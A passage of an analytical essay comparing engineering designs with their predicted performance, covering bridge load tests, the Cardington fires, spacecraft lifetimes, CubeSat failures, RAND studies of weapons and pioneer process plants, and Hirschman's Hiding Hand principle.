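Redundancy also helps, because a heavily loaded girder passes some of its load to its neighbours. *Bridge Reliability Evaluation Using Load Tests* reports that measured forces in bridge members are consistently lower than calculated ones.

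*Diagnostic Testing of a Bridge* (Bakht and Csagoly, 1980) describes a test of a bridge that had shown signs of distress and that conventional analysis had judged unsafe for normal traffic. The test revealed the causes of the distress, which simple repairs could remove, and showed that the bridge spread its load better than the analysis had assumed. But according to TRB's *Primer on Bridge Load Testing*, bridges in Serbia, Switzerland and France collapsed during the load tests that engineers once relied on before opening a bridge.

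The good results probably overstate how cautious the calculations are. Engineers often test a bridge because its calculated capacity is too low, and some of those calculations are low only because of an error. Even if errors were balanced across all bridges, the tested ones would tend to be stronger than calculated, which is the optimizer's curse in reverse.

Most tests also stop far short of collapse. Engineers measure how the bridge distributes an ordinary load and infer how much it could carry. That estimate may be too high, because a bond between slab and girder that holds under a lorry may slip before the bridge reaches its limit.

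### The Cardington fires

In the mid-1990s, British Steel and the Building Research Establishment (BRE) set fire to parts of a full-size steel-framed building inside an old airship hangar at Cardington, England. SteelConstruction.info's *Cardington fire test data* lists four tests by British Steel and two by BRE. The first heated a single beam and the floor around it. Later fires burned gas, stacks of wood or office furniture in compartments of up to 340 square metres.

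The researchers put fire protection on the columns but left the beams bare. The beams reached as much as 1,100°C, a temperature at which steel has almost none of its normal strength. One column gave way locally in one of the tests, but the building never collapsed.

The simple methods in the design codes assess each part of a building separately. They treat the floor slab as a strip that carries its load by bending between beams, so they predict that the floor will fail once the beams do. At Cardington, the floors sagged by as much as 60 centimetres and began to carry load like a hammock, with the steel mesh in the concrete pulling on the edges of the slab, an effect called tensile membrane action. *Steel Buildings in Europe* gives this as the main reason for the building's large reserves, and suggests that some of the fire protection on steel buildings is unnecessary.

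The lower-bound theorem doesn't explain this result, because the floors moved far too much for it to apply. A structure that goes beyond its designers' assumptions doesn't always get weaker. Large movements made the load worse at Tacoma Narrows, but at Cardington they gave the floors a new way to carry their load.

It isn't clear how surprised the researchers were. Newman (1999) notes that there was already reason to think the part-by-part approach might be too cautious, based on how buildings had performed in real fires. So the researchers presumably expected the building to do better than the codes implied, even if they couldn't have said by how much.

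### Why a design life is not a forecast

Suppose a customer requires that a machine have a 95 per cent chance of surviving 90 days. Suppose also that its failure rate is constant, so that a machine that has run for 1,000 days is no more likely to fail tomorrow than a new one. The chance of surviving *t* days is then e^(−*t*/*m*), where *m* is the average life. Setting this to 0.95 at 90 days gives

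*m* = 90 / −ln(0.95) ≈ 1,755 days

The median life is *m* × ln 2, or about 1,216 days, which is more than 13 times the design life, even though the builders only just met the requirement and nothing surprising happened.

This is an illustration, not a description of any real spacecraft, and the answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Chance of surviving 90 days | Failure rate | Median life |
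|---|---|---|
| 90% | constant | 592 days |
| 95% | constant | 1,216 days |
| 99% | constant | 6,207 days |
| 95% | rises with the square of age | 214 days |

The last row is more realistic for a machine with motors and bearings, which wear out. Even in that row, the median machine lasts more than twice its design life. If we mistook the 90 days for a central prediction, we would call all four medians radical outperformance.

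### Opportunity, Ingenuity and Voyager

Three NASA spacecraft are the usual examples of machines that outlived their plans.

| Spacecraft | Original plan | Result | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | 90 Martian days | about 5,111 Martian days | 57 |
| Ingenuity | up to 5 flights | 72 flights | 14 |
| Voyager 1 | 5 years | 49 years, with data interrupted since November 2026 | nearly 10 |

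The rover Opportunity landed on Mars in January 2004 for a planned 90-day mission and last sent a signal in June 2018. If it had a 95 per cent chance of surviving the first 90 days and a constant failure rate, its chance of lasting until 2018 was about 5 per cent. If its builders had aimed for a 99 per cent chance of surviving 90 days, its chance of lasting that long would have been better than even. So we can't tell from the 90-day target alone whether its long life was remarkable.

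Opportunity did benefit from at least one good surprise. Its designers expected dust to build up on its solar panels and gradually cut off its power, but gusts of wind repeatedly blew the dust away. The wind had no connection with the rover's purpose, and it added years to its life. (A dust storm ended the mission in the end, by blocking the sunlight.)

NASA sent Ingenuity, a small helicopter, to Mars to show that powered flight there was possible. It planned a test programme of five flights, which was not an estimate of when the helicopter would break. NASA kept flying it because it still worked, until rotor blade damage during a landing in January 2024 ended its flights.

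Voyager 1 left Earth in 1977 on an initial mission of five years, according to El Cronista's *NASA confirms a historic Voyager 1 milestone*. That was again a plan rather than a forecast, but managers made forecasts later. Antena 3's *Voyager 1, în pericol*, a Romanian report based on CNN's coverage, says that managers have for decades put the spacecraft's remaining life at three to five years. If so, they were repeatedly too pessimistic, which is better evidence that Voyager 1 exceeded expectations than the fact that it outlasted its original five-year plan.

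However, engineers have had to work for that extra life. According to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Voyager 1 Conserves Power, Resolves Brief Communications Pause* (2026), each Voyager loses about 4 watts of power a year as its plutonium decays. In September 2026, engineers simultaneously swapped three devices on Voyager 1 for lower-power alternatives. Otherwise, they would have had to switch off another instrument as early as summer 2027. NASA expects the same change on Voyager 2 to keep its three remaining instruments running for at least an extra year. The managers' forecasts may have been reasonable for a spacecraft whose engineers found no new ways to keep it running.

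Voyager 1 also does much less than it once did. Only two of its ten instruments were still in use in late 2026, although engineers had switched some off because their work at the planets was over. NASA's *Voyager 1 Engineers Analyze Data Issue, Ready to Confirm Light-day* (2026) reports that the team discovered on 14 November that the spacecraft had stopped sending science and engineering data. IBTimes UK's *NASA's Voyager 1 Hits Historic One Light-Day Milestone* reports that its radio signal still reaches Earth, so the transmitter works and the antenna points the right way. Engineers suspect a fault in the computer that collects and formats the data.

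*Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that NASA had nothing new to announce on 27 November. In 2023, a single faulty chip caused the same symptoms, and engineers restored normal operations by June 2024 after moving the software off it. They may be able to do something similar again, but a command and its reply now take two days.

### The satellites that fail early

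People remember Opportunity because it lasted so long, but few remember Beagle 2, a British lander that reached Mars a month earlier and never sent a signal. If twenty of the 95 per cent machines from the illustration had a constant failure rate, on average one would fail before day 90 and the longest-lived would last about 6,300 days, or 70 times its design life. Anyone who heard only about the longest-lived machine would think its builders had been far too modest.

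Small satellites are a better sample, because researchers have tried to count all of them. Many are CubeSats, built from standard 10-centimetre cubes. Michael Swartwout, of Saint Louis University, keeps a database of how they perform. *Only Half of the CubeSats Deployed into Space Work* (Schultz, 2016) summarizes a talk in which he said that about 25 per cent of recent CubeSats were dead on arrival in orbit and another 12 per cent failed early. About half were full or partial successes.

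Experience makes a big difference. The Space Review reports that Swartwout found only about a quarter of university satellites completed their full mission. About a quarter of satellites from universities that build them often and have plenty of resources were dead on arrival or failed early, compared with more than three fifths of those from independent universities that had launched three or fewer.

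NASA (2019) counted all small satellites launched from 2000 to 2016, not just those from universities. Of these missions, 41.3 per cent failed at least partly. The satellite failed completely in 24.2 per cent of missions and partly in another 11 per cent, which leaves about 6 per cent for rocket failures.

The record of CubeSats seems to be improving. About half failed in 2008, while in 2018 roughly a quarter were lost too early to meet their main objectives. There are also many more of them now, and Kulu (2024) counts 2,714 nanosatellites launched by the end of September 2024. Kulu warns against judging them all by the same standard, because an ambitious satellite that partly works may achieve more than a simple one that works completely.

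These failures fit the asymmetry argument well. Swartwout blames most of them on beginners who barely understand conditions in space and do little or no testing before launch. Swartwout's *The First One Hundred CubeSats* also reports several design and construction errors in university satellites that their builders could have corrected. Teams like these launch their systems before anyone has removed the bad surprises. The Opportunity and Voyager teams had already found many of the bad surprises because they tested far more before launch.

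But a dead satellite or a long-lived rover may have performed about as its builders forecast. One speaker quoted by The Space Review said that CubeSat builders have to accept failure as an option. A student team that privately gives its satellite an even chance of working will be sad if it fails, but not very surprised.

### Does beating a cautious figure count?

A system can outlast its design life or outperform a code calculation without exceeding its designers' expectations. An engineer who uses a formula designed to leave out the bond between slab and girder knows that the real bridge is probably stronger.

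The bridges are still evidence against the asymmetry argument, which assumes that designers have already used the helpful effects they know of. Structural engineers often leave out helpful effects they can't rely on, while trying to count every harmful effect they know of. The effects left out of the calculation therefore tend to help. In Fisher's geometric model, even a slight tendency of this kind was enough to reverse the odds in a complex design.

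This tendency comes partly from physics and partly from a professional habit, and neither may apply in other fields of engineering. Designers of a rocket engine can't ignore half of its thrust to be safe, because the rocket would be too heavy to build. Software has no equivalent of ductility, so one line of code can't take over when another gives the wrong answer. The success of bridges is therefore weak evidence about how rockets or software will perform.

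Some load paths were unexpected, and the title of Bakht and Jaeger's paper suggests that such surprises were common. But the published results don't separate the helpful effects that designers had never thought of from those they had deliberately ignored, and only the first kind were unanticipated.

### How users spend the margin

Heavier loads can use up a hidden reserve of strength. In a keynote paper in Iowa State University's *Bridge Research in Progress* (1988), James Cooper of the US Federal Highway Administration noted that many lorries had become heavier than designers assumed, and that simplified, cautious analysis had made up for this. He complained that tests showing low stresses had raised "unrealistic expectations for reserve strength", although he agreed that some bridges had spare capacity.

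Suppose a bridge can safely carry 30 per cent more than its designers calculated, but lorries have become 20 per cent heavier than the designers assumed. The heavier lorries already use most of the extra capacity. If officials then see the 30 per cent figure in a test report and raise the weight limit by another 30 per cent, the bridge will be overloaded.

Using some of the reserve is often sensible. *Bridge Load Testing*, a review of current practice, explains that authorities have used test results to keep bridges open without restricting legal loads more than necessary. Closing a sound bridge because of a crude calculation wastes money and sends traffic on long detours.

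Designers use up the reserve too, once they can calculate it. *Structural and Stress Analysis* notes that plastic design generally produces more economical structures. After Cardington, engineers developed ways to calculate the hammock effect so that they could leave some beams without fire protection. A building designed with these methods may be just as safe as its calculations require, but it will have less strength beyond what was calculated. Results from old structures may therefore be a poor guide to how much new ones will exceed their calculations.

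Relying on a reserve also makes mistakes dangerous that were once harmless. In an older building with protected beams, the builders might have left some steel mesh out of a floor slab without anyone ever noticing. If the designers are counting on that slab to hold up the floor in a fire, the floor could collapse because the mesh is missing.

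## Measured performance against prediction

Bridge load tests compare a bridge's measured performance with a calculation that deliberately omits some factors. Weapons and chemical plants are a better test of designers' foresight, because someone usually recorded the missile's expected range or the plant's expected output beforehand. Between the late 1950s and the early 1980s, RAND researchers collected many of these predictions and compared them with the results. On average, the weapons came close to their performance goals, while new kinds of chemical plant fell well short.

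### Weapons of the 1950s

Marshall and Meckling looked at 22 American fighters, bombers, cargo and tanker aircraft, and missiles. Most fell short of expectations in at least one respect. Reliability was worse than expected more often than not, and range or accuracy was sometimes worse too. But the shortfalls were usually small compared with the overruns in cost and time, and some systems did somewhat better than expected.

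These results aren't tabulated, so we can't calculate an average outcome ratio for performance. Most systems missed at least one target, but this is weak evidence that the forecasts were too optimistic. A system with five performance targets and an independent, even chance of beating each one will miss at least one 97 per cent of the time, so unbiased forecasts would have led to much the same finding.

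For each military programme, Marshall and Meckling divided the latest figure for unit production cost by the earliest estimate. Some of the latest figures were also estimates, because the military had cancelled the programme or hadn't finished it. The raw ratios averaged 6.5, and the ratio for one missile was 57.6. Some of the increase came from inflation, and more came from buying fewer units than planned, which raises the cost of each one. Two analysts separately adjusted the figures for both effects and got average ratios of 3.2 and 2.4.

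A ratio of 2.4 is a rise of 140 per cent, and a ratio of 3.2 is a rise of 220 per cent. Marshall and Meckling write that the latest estimates exceeded the earliest by "some 240 to 300 per cent", apparently treating the ratio as the increase.

The averages also make the typical system look worse than it was, because a few systems, mostly missiles, had ratios of 6 or more. The median ratio is only about 1.5 in both versions. The two analysts' judgements mattered a good deal, too. Five of the 22 systems cost less than the first estimate in one version, and none did in the other.

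Only ten of the systems had usable dates. On average, they took 1.5 times as long as predicted to enter service, and the worst took 2.5 times as long.

Marshall and Meckling explain that performance held up better than cost and time because the armed forces wrote detailed performance requirements and took them seriously. Contractors faced heavier penalties for missing a requirement than for being late or over budget. So when the electronics couldn't meet the requirements on budget and on time, the military usually paid more, waited longer, or both. A guidance system meant to weigh a few hundred pounds might end up weighing a ton, and a programme that planned for fifteen test articles might need forty-five.

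This makes finished weapons a poor test of how surprises affect a design on its first run. Before anyone measures a new missile's range for the record, its engineers may have spent years finding and fixing whatever limited that range. Much of the harm from bad surprises then appears as extra cost and delay. We can't attribute the whole overrun to such surprises, though, because contractors also had an incentive to bid low and the military kept changing what it wanted.

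Marshall and Meckling also had technical experts sort the systems by how large a technical advance each one attempted:

| Technical advance | Number of systems | Average cost ratio, first version | Average cost ratio, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 6 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Medium | 6 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Large | 10 | 5.0 | 3.4 |

The pattern is strong, but if the experts knew which programmes had gone badly, they may have been more likely to remember those as ambitious. On the other hand, the table may understate the effect of novelty. Three of the ten most ambitious systems had low ratios because their earliest surviving estimates came from late in development, when the estimators already knew a lot about the systems.

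### Weapons of the 1960s and 1970s

*The Weapons Acquisition Process* (Peck and Scherer, 1962), a separate Harvard study, covered twelve weapon programmes and seven commercial products. Williamson quotes its finding that programmes with longer delays tended to have larger cost overruns. If buyers had mostly been paying more to finish sooner, the programmes with the largest overruns should have had the shortest delays. Technical trouble is a more likely explanation, because it both raises costs and causes delays.

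RAND's later studies quantified performance. Perry, Smith and colleagues (1971), in *System Acquisition Strategies*, collected data on 24 systems from the 1960s, including aircraft, missiles, torpedoes and a tank. They asked the officer in charge of each project to name the four or five most important performance measures, then compared the system's results on those measures with the predictions made when development began. Dews, Smith and colleagues (1979), in *Acquisition Policy Effectiveness*, made a similar comparison for 32 systems from the 1970s, using the Defense Department's quarterly reports.

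| Average ratio of result to goal | 1960s systems | 1970s systems |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | about 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Time | 1.15 | 1.13 |
| Cost | about 1.4 | 1.20 |

A ratio below 1 in this table always means better than planned, because the researchers inverted measures such as range, where more is better. A missile that flew twice as far as planned would score 0.5 for range, and one that cost twice as much as planned would score 2 for cost.

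Measured performance showed almost no bias relative to predictions, but it varied widely. In both decades, individual measures ranged from about half as good as planned to about twice as good. Perry and colleagues write that a system's final performance was likely to differ from the original specification by 30 or 40 per cent.

The asymmetry argument can still hold despite this result, because buyers made up for the harm from unanticipated features with money and time, and also by buying fewer weapons. If such features mostly do harm, average performance should be worse than planned without that compensation. In the 1970s programmes, the savings from cutting quantities almost exactly cancelled the other cost increases, so total cost stayed close to plan but the armed forces got fewer weapons.

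Some systems may also have beaten their original goals because the buyer later asked for more. Perry and colleagues attribute about half of the cost growth in the 1960s to changes in a programme's objectives, which generally meant more demanding performance requirements. If the air force orders a radar with a range of 100 miles, then decides it needs 150 and pays for the improvement, the finished radar will far exceed its original specification even if it performs exactly as its designers expected.

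The 1970s goals were also more like requirements than central predictions, because officials approved them at the start of full-scale development. If the designers privately expected to beat every goal by 10 per cent, an average ratio of 1 would mean that they had been disappointed.

The samples probably also make performance look better than it was. A project officer asked for the most important measures might name speed and range but leave out reliability, which was the most common disappointment in the 1950s. For the 1970s, Dews and colleagues could use only tested measures from systems already approved for production. Only 13 programmes had reached that stage, and the comparison left out the B-1 bomber and the Condor missile because the government had cancelled them.

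However, widely scattered ratios that average exactly 1 have a geometric mean a little below 1, so by that measure the typical result was slightly better than the goal.

*Defense Acquisitions* (2003), by the GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, reports that the agency's reviews over the previous twenty years had consistently found performance shortfalls in weapon programmes, along with higher costs and delays. This doesn't necessarily contradict RAND's more favourable findings. If results scatter widely around the goal, about half of the measures will fall short of it, and auditors have more reason to write about those than about the ones that exceed it.

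### Pioneer process plants

Chemical plants show more clearly how a new design performs before anyone has had years to improve it. *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981) covers 44 plants in the United States and Canada that make chemicals, refine oil or process minerals. Most used some technology new to commercial production, and a few standard plants served as a baseline. The US Department of Energy funded the study to learn what to expect from plants that would make synthetic fuel from coal and shale.

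In the first phase of the research, RAND examined ten energy plant projects (Merrow, Chapel and Worthing, 1979, *A Review of Cost Estimation in New Technologies*). Cost estimates for all ten rose greatly as the projects went on. Only four of the plants were built, and three of those performed poorly.

The larger study had usable production records for 43 plants. Merrow, Phillips and Myers measured each plant's average output between the seventh and twelfth months after start-up, as a percentage of its design capacity. They skipped the first six months because every plant needs some time for adjustments and repairs.

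Planners normally assume that a plant will produce 85 to 95 per cent of its design capacity, with the rest lost to maintenance. The 43 plants averaged 72 per cent. If we take 90 per cent as the central prediction, the average outcome ratio is 0.8. Twenty-two plants failed to reach 85 per cent, and nearly a quarter produced half their design capacity or less. Many in that last group never recovered, and their owners permanently lowered the plants' official capacity.

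Almost all of the shortfall was in plants that used new technology. Merrow and colleagues divided each plant into steps, such as a reaction or a separation, and counted those that nobody had used commercially before. The nine plants with no new steps averaged 94 per cent of capacity, while the other 34 averaged 66 per cent.

Judging by the 94 per cent figure, planners seem to have forecast familiar plants fairly well, or even a little cautiously. Owners sometimes buy oversized equipment to make sure they reach the design capacity, so a familiar plant can exceed it. The planners' main mistake was to forecast the same 85 to 95 per cent for plants with new technology.

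### Calculating a plant's output

Merrow and colleagues fitted an equation to the 43 plants, which lets us estimate how much each kind of novelty costs:

output = 85.77 − 9.69*N* + 0.33*B* − 4.12*W* − 17.91*S*

Here *N* is the number of new steps, each of which lowers the expected output by almost 10 per cent of design capacity. *B* is the percentage of the plant's heat and mass balance equations that come from measurements at earlier plants instead of theory. These equations track the energy and material flowing into and out of every step, and engineers use them to size each piece of equipment. *W* is the company engineers' rating, from 0 to 5, of how much trouble they had designing a way to handle the plant's waste. *S* is 1 if the plant mainly processes solids and 0 if it processes liquids or gases.

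We can compare a fairly familiar plant that handles liquids with a novel one that handles solids:

| | Familiar plant | Effect on output | Novel plant | Effect on output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | 85.8 | | 85.8 |
| New steps | 1 | −9.7 | 3 | −29.1 |
| Balances known from earlier plants | 70% | +23.1 | 25% | +8.3 |
| Waste difficulty | 2 | −8.2 | 3 | −12.4 |
| Material | liquid | 0 | solid | −17.9 |
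| Expected output | | 91% | | 35% |

A planner who assumed 90 per cent for both plants would be almost exactly right about the familiar one, but the novel plant's outcome ratio would be only about 0.39.

The equation accounts for about 90 per cent of the variation in the 43 plants' output, and three quarters of its estimates are within about 10 percentage points of the true figure. But Merrow and colleagues chose its four variables from about two dozen candidates because those four fitted these plants best. With so many candidates and so few plants, some of the fit is probably luck, and the equation would presumably do worse on new plants.

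The equation also gives implausible answers at the extremes. It predicts that a liquids plant with no new steps, no waste problems and every balance known from experience will produce 119 per cent of its design capacity. Merrow and colleagues warn that the predictions become less certain the more a plant differs from the average one in their sample.

Companies took part voluntarily and had the final say over which plants to include. RAND asked them not to pick a plant solely because its cost or output had been far from expectations, but couldn't check whether they complied. Incomplete records ruled out another 14 plants. RAND had also asked for plants that were more innovative than average, so 72 per cent isn't an estimate for chemical plants in general. The engineers rated the waste problems after startup, when they already knew how well each plant worked.

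### Why new plants fall short

After adjusting for the number of new steps, neither the total number of steps in a plant nor how often it connected proven steps in untried ways made a detectable difference to its performance, though one might expect both to cause trouble.

Plants with many steps or many new connections apparently did no worse than others, as they should have if unexpected interactions between parts were the main reason for low output. This fits poorly with theories like Perrow's, in which such interactions cause accidents. Low output seems instead to have come from new steps that didn't work as intended and from poor knowledge of what flowed between steps. But 43 plants is a small sample for detecting a modest effect, and low output is a different problem from a catastrophic accident.

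Plants that process solids illustrate how much knowledge matters. The 15 plants that processed solids averaged only 49 per cent of capacity, compared with 84 per cent for the 28 that processed liquids or gases. The solids plants had only slightly more new steps, but their engineers knew roughly a quarter of the heat and mass balances from earlier plants, compared with nearly 70 per cent for the others. Merrow and colleagues strongly suspect that theories of how solids behave are much more primitive than those for liquids and gases, so experience with one plant is a poor guide to the next.

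Like the chain in the earlier example, a continuous plant is limited by its weakest part, so errors in the balances can reduce output even when they aren't biased in either direction. Suppose engineers make one reactor 20 per cent too small and another 20 per cent too large. The small one limits the whole plant to 80 per cent of its design capacity, and the large one's extra capacity goes unused.

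The reactors give the asymmetry argument some support, because only one of the two errors had any effect, and that effect was bad. But as with the late satellite teams, planners could have allowed for the average loss in advance, so the shortfall against the 90 per cent they expected is partly a forecasting error.

What happened before the plants opened is better evidence of an asymmetry. Merrow and colleagues write that when engineers found an unexpected problem during design, fixing it almost always made the plant more expensive. The fix might be another unit to remove impurities, costlier metal to resist corrosion, or more storage tanks to cover breakdowns. Merrow and colleagues don't count these changes, so it's hard to know how many pleasant discoveries went unrecorded. They also note that such problems often look obvious in retrospect.

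### Wind farms and buildings

Wind farms are easier to judge because their forecasters state a central prediction, the P50, which is the yearly output that a farm has an even chance of exceeding. Lenders often look at the P90 instead, which a farm has a 90 per cent chance of exceeding, so beating it is unremarkable.

Lee and Fields (2021) reviewed comparisons of forecast and actual wind output from around the world. The industry had historically overpredicted output, but they found that this bias had been shrinking. Errors for individual farms were still large.

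Buildings can show the same combination of small bias and large scatter. Turner and Frankel (2008) collected at least a year of energy data from 121 American buildings certified under LEED, a rating scheme for green buildings. The designers' models predicted average energy use quite well. But more than half of the buildings missed their own predictions by over 25 per cent, and slightly more of these fell below the prediction than above it. Owners volunteered their data, and those with high energy bills may have been less willing to do so.

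Whether a system exceeds or falls short of its predicted performance is weak evidence of how its design responds to surprises. A wind farm may produce less than predicted because the forecaster overestimated the wind, and a building may use less energy than predicted because half of its offices are empty.

### First launches of new rockets

The earlier tally of first orbital launches, in which 25 of 48 succeeded, comes from *Our rockets always blow up* (Day, 2006). Day wrote it three days after SpaceX's first rocket, Falcon 1, crashed into the Pacific. Many people had dismissed the loss because they believed new rockets usually fail, and Day replied that most do not.

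He was right, but only just. Adding Falcon 1, which failed and isn't in his list, makes 25 successes out of 49. Another failure by the next new rocket would have brought the successes down to half.

Day thinks even a small failure in a rocket can be catastrophic because rockets have such small margins. An aeroplane that loses an engine can glide to a landing, and some bombers flew home from Germany full of holes. A rocket's first launch is therefore a harsh test, because one bad surprise can destroy the rocket even if a hundred others are harmless or helpful.

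Many of the successful rockets also used older parts. Start-1, Rockot, Shtil and Minotaur all reached orbit at the first attempt, using stages from military missiles that had already flown many times. Thor Able and an early Soviet Kosmos rocket also had missiles as their first stages, with newer stages above them, but both failed.

Rockets introduced since 2006 have had mixed results on their first launches. SpaceX's Falcon 9 reached orbit in 2010, as did United Launch Alliance's Vulcan in 2024 and Blue Origin's New Glenn in 2025. Rocket Lab's Electron failed in 2017 and Isar Aerospace's Spectrum failed in 2025. Japan's H3 failed in 2023, despite the country's decades of experience launching large rockets. These six are only examples, and a full update of Day's tally would need to count every new rocket.

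As with the CubeSats, a tally can't show whether the builders were too optimistic, because it doesn't include the odds they gave themselves.

### Novelty as a predictor of shortfall

For both weapons and chemical plants, forecasts were worst where the technology was newest. Perry and colleagues had experts rate how much new technology each weapon required, on a scale from 1 to 20. An aircraft built from existing parts would get a low score, and a radically new design such as Concorde got about 18. Costs were reasonably predictable for programmes that scored below about 12. When a programme scored higher and lasted more than five years, its first cost estimate was almost worthless.

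The average score fell from 12.2 in the 1950s to 8.9 in the 1960s, and overruns became less extreme. The forecasts looked better mainly because the military was attempting easier projects. After allowing for technical advance and the length of development, Harman (1971), in *Acquisition Cost Experience and Predictability*, found essentially no change in forecasting accuracy between the two decades.

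The link with novelty is consistent with Fisher's geometric model. A new kind of plant probably has more and larger surprises than a familiar one, and in that model larger surprises do disproportionate harm. A new plant should also be further from its best point, which leaves more room for lucky accidents, but it can have more of these than an old plant and still do much worse overall.

The weapons evidence is mostly about cost, though. The performance ratios for the 1960s and 1970s average about 1 across all the systems, and RAND didn't break them down by technical advance. The evidence that novelty also worsens performance comes mainly from the chemical plants.

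### Feedback and penalties

Forecasts of wind farm output have become less biased, which may be because forecasters have unusually good conditions for learning. A meter records what each farm produces, and a firm that forecasts many similar farms soon finds out if its method is too optimistic.

The planners of pioneer plants had much less to learn from. Few companies built many such plants, and companies treated their results as trade secrets. RAND had to sign confidentiality agreements with 34 firms to collect data on its 44 plants, because no existing collection covered more than one company. It isn't very surprising that planners kept using the figures that worked for familiar plants.

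Weapon designers learn the most from testing real hardware. In the 1970s, the Defense Department began to require more tests before approving a system for development or production, and encouraged rival contractors to build competing prototypes. Dews and colleagues compared four programmes with substantial competition of this kind with six that had little or none. Performance ratios averaged 0.98 in the competitive programmes and 1.07 in the others, while cost ratios averaged 1.16 and 1.53. With only ten programmes, the differences could easily have a cause other than competition.

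Cost overruns were also 10 to 20 percentage points smaller in the 1970s than in the 1960s. Dews and colleagues think the new policies were the main reason, but many of the programmes still had years to run. The 17 that were more than three years past the start of full-scale development had an average cost ratio of 1.34, compared with 1.20 for the whole group.

Penalties seem to help when somebody can keep paying until the system works. Weapons contractors faced the heaviest penalties for poor performance, and the government covered most of the extra cost. Chemical plants were less likely to have somebody who could keep paying, although their owners had plenty of reason to care about performance. Merrow and colleagues calculated that a shale oil plant could earn a normal profit by selling oil at less than $40 a barrel if it ran at 85 per cent of capacity, but would need more than $60 at 50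 per cent. It would need more than $50 even if it ran at 30 per cent for only the first three years and at 90 per cent after that.

Owners could in principle have spent more to fix a disappointing plant, as the air force did with its missiles. But Merrow and colleagues note that a plant still performing badly after a year usually needs a large new investment, which the price of the product has to cover. Some owners did better by accepting the lower output, and in the worst cases an owner may abandon the plant for its scrap value.

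## Whether unexpected solutions offset unexpected difficulties

Some owners of disappointing chemical plants could only accept the lower output, but people in trouble often find solutions that nobody had planned. The economist Albert Hirschman argued that planners fail to foresee many difficulties, but also fail to foresee how inventive people become when those difficulties arise. If he was right, a project with many bad surprises could still turn out about as well as its planners expected.

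### The flowering bamboo

*The principle of the hiding hand* (Hirschman, 1967) begins with a paper mill on the Karnaphuli river in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh. The mill opened in 1953 and pulped bamboo from forests upstream. In its seventh year, the bamboo that supplied about 85 per cent of its raw material flowered and died, an event that occurs only once every 50 to 70 years. People knew that flowering kills bamboo, but not that the dead stems would fall apart on the way downriver. New shoots would take years to reach a usable size.

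The managers first imported pulp, which was expensive. Then they arranged to collect bamboo from villages across East Pakistan, where boats could carry it cheaply. They also cut other timber nearby and began testing faster-growing species on six square miles of land. Hirschman thought the mill might end up with a more varied supply than it started with, and he asked whether this was pure luck or something we should expect.

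His answer amounts to this argument:

1. Planners underestimate the difficulties that a project will meet.
2. They also underestimate their ability to solve problems, because nobody can count on a new idea before having it.
3. The two errors are of roughly similar size.
4. So a project can succeed despite difficulties that would have stopped it if the planners had foreseen them.

He called this the Hiding Hand, after Adam Smith's invisible hand, because it hides difficulties from people who would otherwise not dare to start.

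Suppose a mill costs 100 and its planners expect it to earn 120. Difficulties will cost another 40, and its managers will find solutions worth 35. A planner who foresees neither expects a gain of 20 and builds the mill. A planner who foresees only the difficulties expects a loss of 20 and decides not to build it. The mill would gain 15, so the planner who foresaw less made the better decision. But if the solutions were worth only 10, the mill would lose 10, and the planner who foresaw the difficulties would be right not to build it.

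Hirschman thought that people try hardest when they have already committed too much money and pride to give up. He compared two British colonial projects in East Africa that ran into financial trouble early. The managers of a groundnut scheme abandoned it after a few years. The Owen Falls hydroelectric station in Uganda was harder to abandon, so when the expected local industry failed to appear, the electricity board built power lines to customers in Kenya and in other Ugandan towns. Even so, Hirschman conceded that the station might have been a poor investment.

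He also conceded that people have to be "rather lucky" for the Hiding Hand to lead them into problems they can solve. He thought that planners exaggerate benefits at least as often as they understate costs, and that the two errors together have often led to disaster.

### A test on 2,062 projects

Flyvbjerg and Sunstein (2015), in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand*, tested the idea on 2,062 infrastructure projects from 104 countries, dating from 1927 to 2013. They calculated a cost ratio for each project by dividing its inflation-adjusted construction cost by the forecast at the time of the decision to build. They calculated a benefit ratio by dividing actual first-year use, such as traffic or electricity generated, by the forecast. They called the Hiding Hand "benevolent" if a project's benefit ratio was higher than its cost ratio, and "malevolent" otherwise.

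| Project type | Average cost ratio | Average benefit ratio | Share benevolent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dams | 1.96 | 0.89 | 18% |
| Rail | 1.40 | 0.66 | 17% |
| Roads | 1.24 | 0.96 | 25% |
| Bridges | 1.32 | 0.96 | 38% |
| All eight types | 1.39 | 0.90 | 22% |

On average, projects cost 39 per cent more than forecast and were used 10 per cent less than forecast. The cost figure comes from 1,603 projects and the benefit figure from 786. Only 327 projects had both, so the last column covers a sixth of the database. Dams make up almost a quarter of those 327, about twice their share of the whole database. This doesn't explain the result, because malevolent cases outnumber benevolent ones for every type of project.

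It helps to see what the two labels mean. A project's actual ratio of benefits to costs is

forecast ratio × (benefit ratio ÷ cost ratio)

so a benevolent project is simply one that gave better value than forecast. A malevolent project may still have been worth building. If planners forecast benefits of 1.4 times the cost, and the project costs 20 per cent more than forecast but has 10 per cent more users, its benefits are still 1.28 times its cost. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein would nevertheless count it as malevolent. They would count a project as benevolent if it cost 20 per cent less than forecast and had 10 per cent fewer users, although it may not have met any unexpected difficulty.

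The labels also don't show whether anybody solved a problem. Germany's Karlsruhe–Bretten light railway exceeded its cost forecast by 78 per cent and its usage forecast by 158 per cent, making it one of the clearest benevolent cases. Its managers may have been ingenious, or the forecasters may just have underestimated demand. Hirschman distinguished between these explanations. The historian John Sawyer had already described nineteenth-century American projects in which underestimated demand made up for underestimated cost, and Hirschman objected that Sawyer left the extra demand unexplained. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein's test fits Sawyer's version better than Hirschman's.

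Only 22 per cent of the projects gave better value than forecast, far below the half or so expected if the forecasts had been unbiased. But choosing projects by their forecasts could produce a similar share. If cost and benefit errors are unrelated and roughly follow bell curves, about a quarter of the selected projects would count as benevolent with the honest 30 per cent errors in Eliasson and Fosgerau's simulations. The low share therefore shows that forecasts were too favourable, but not that people were bad at solving problems.

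### Hirschman's eleven cases

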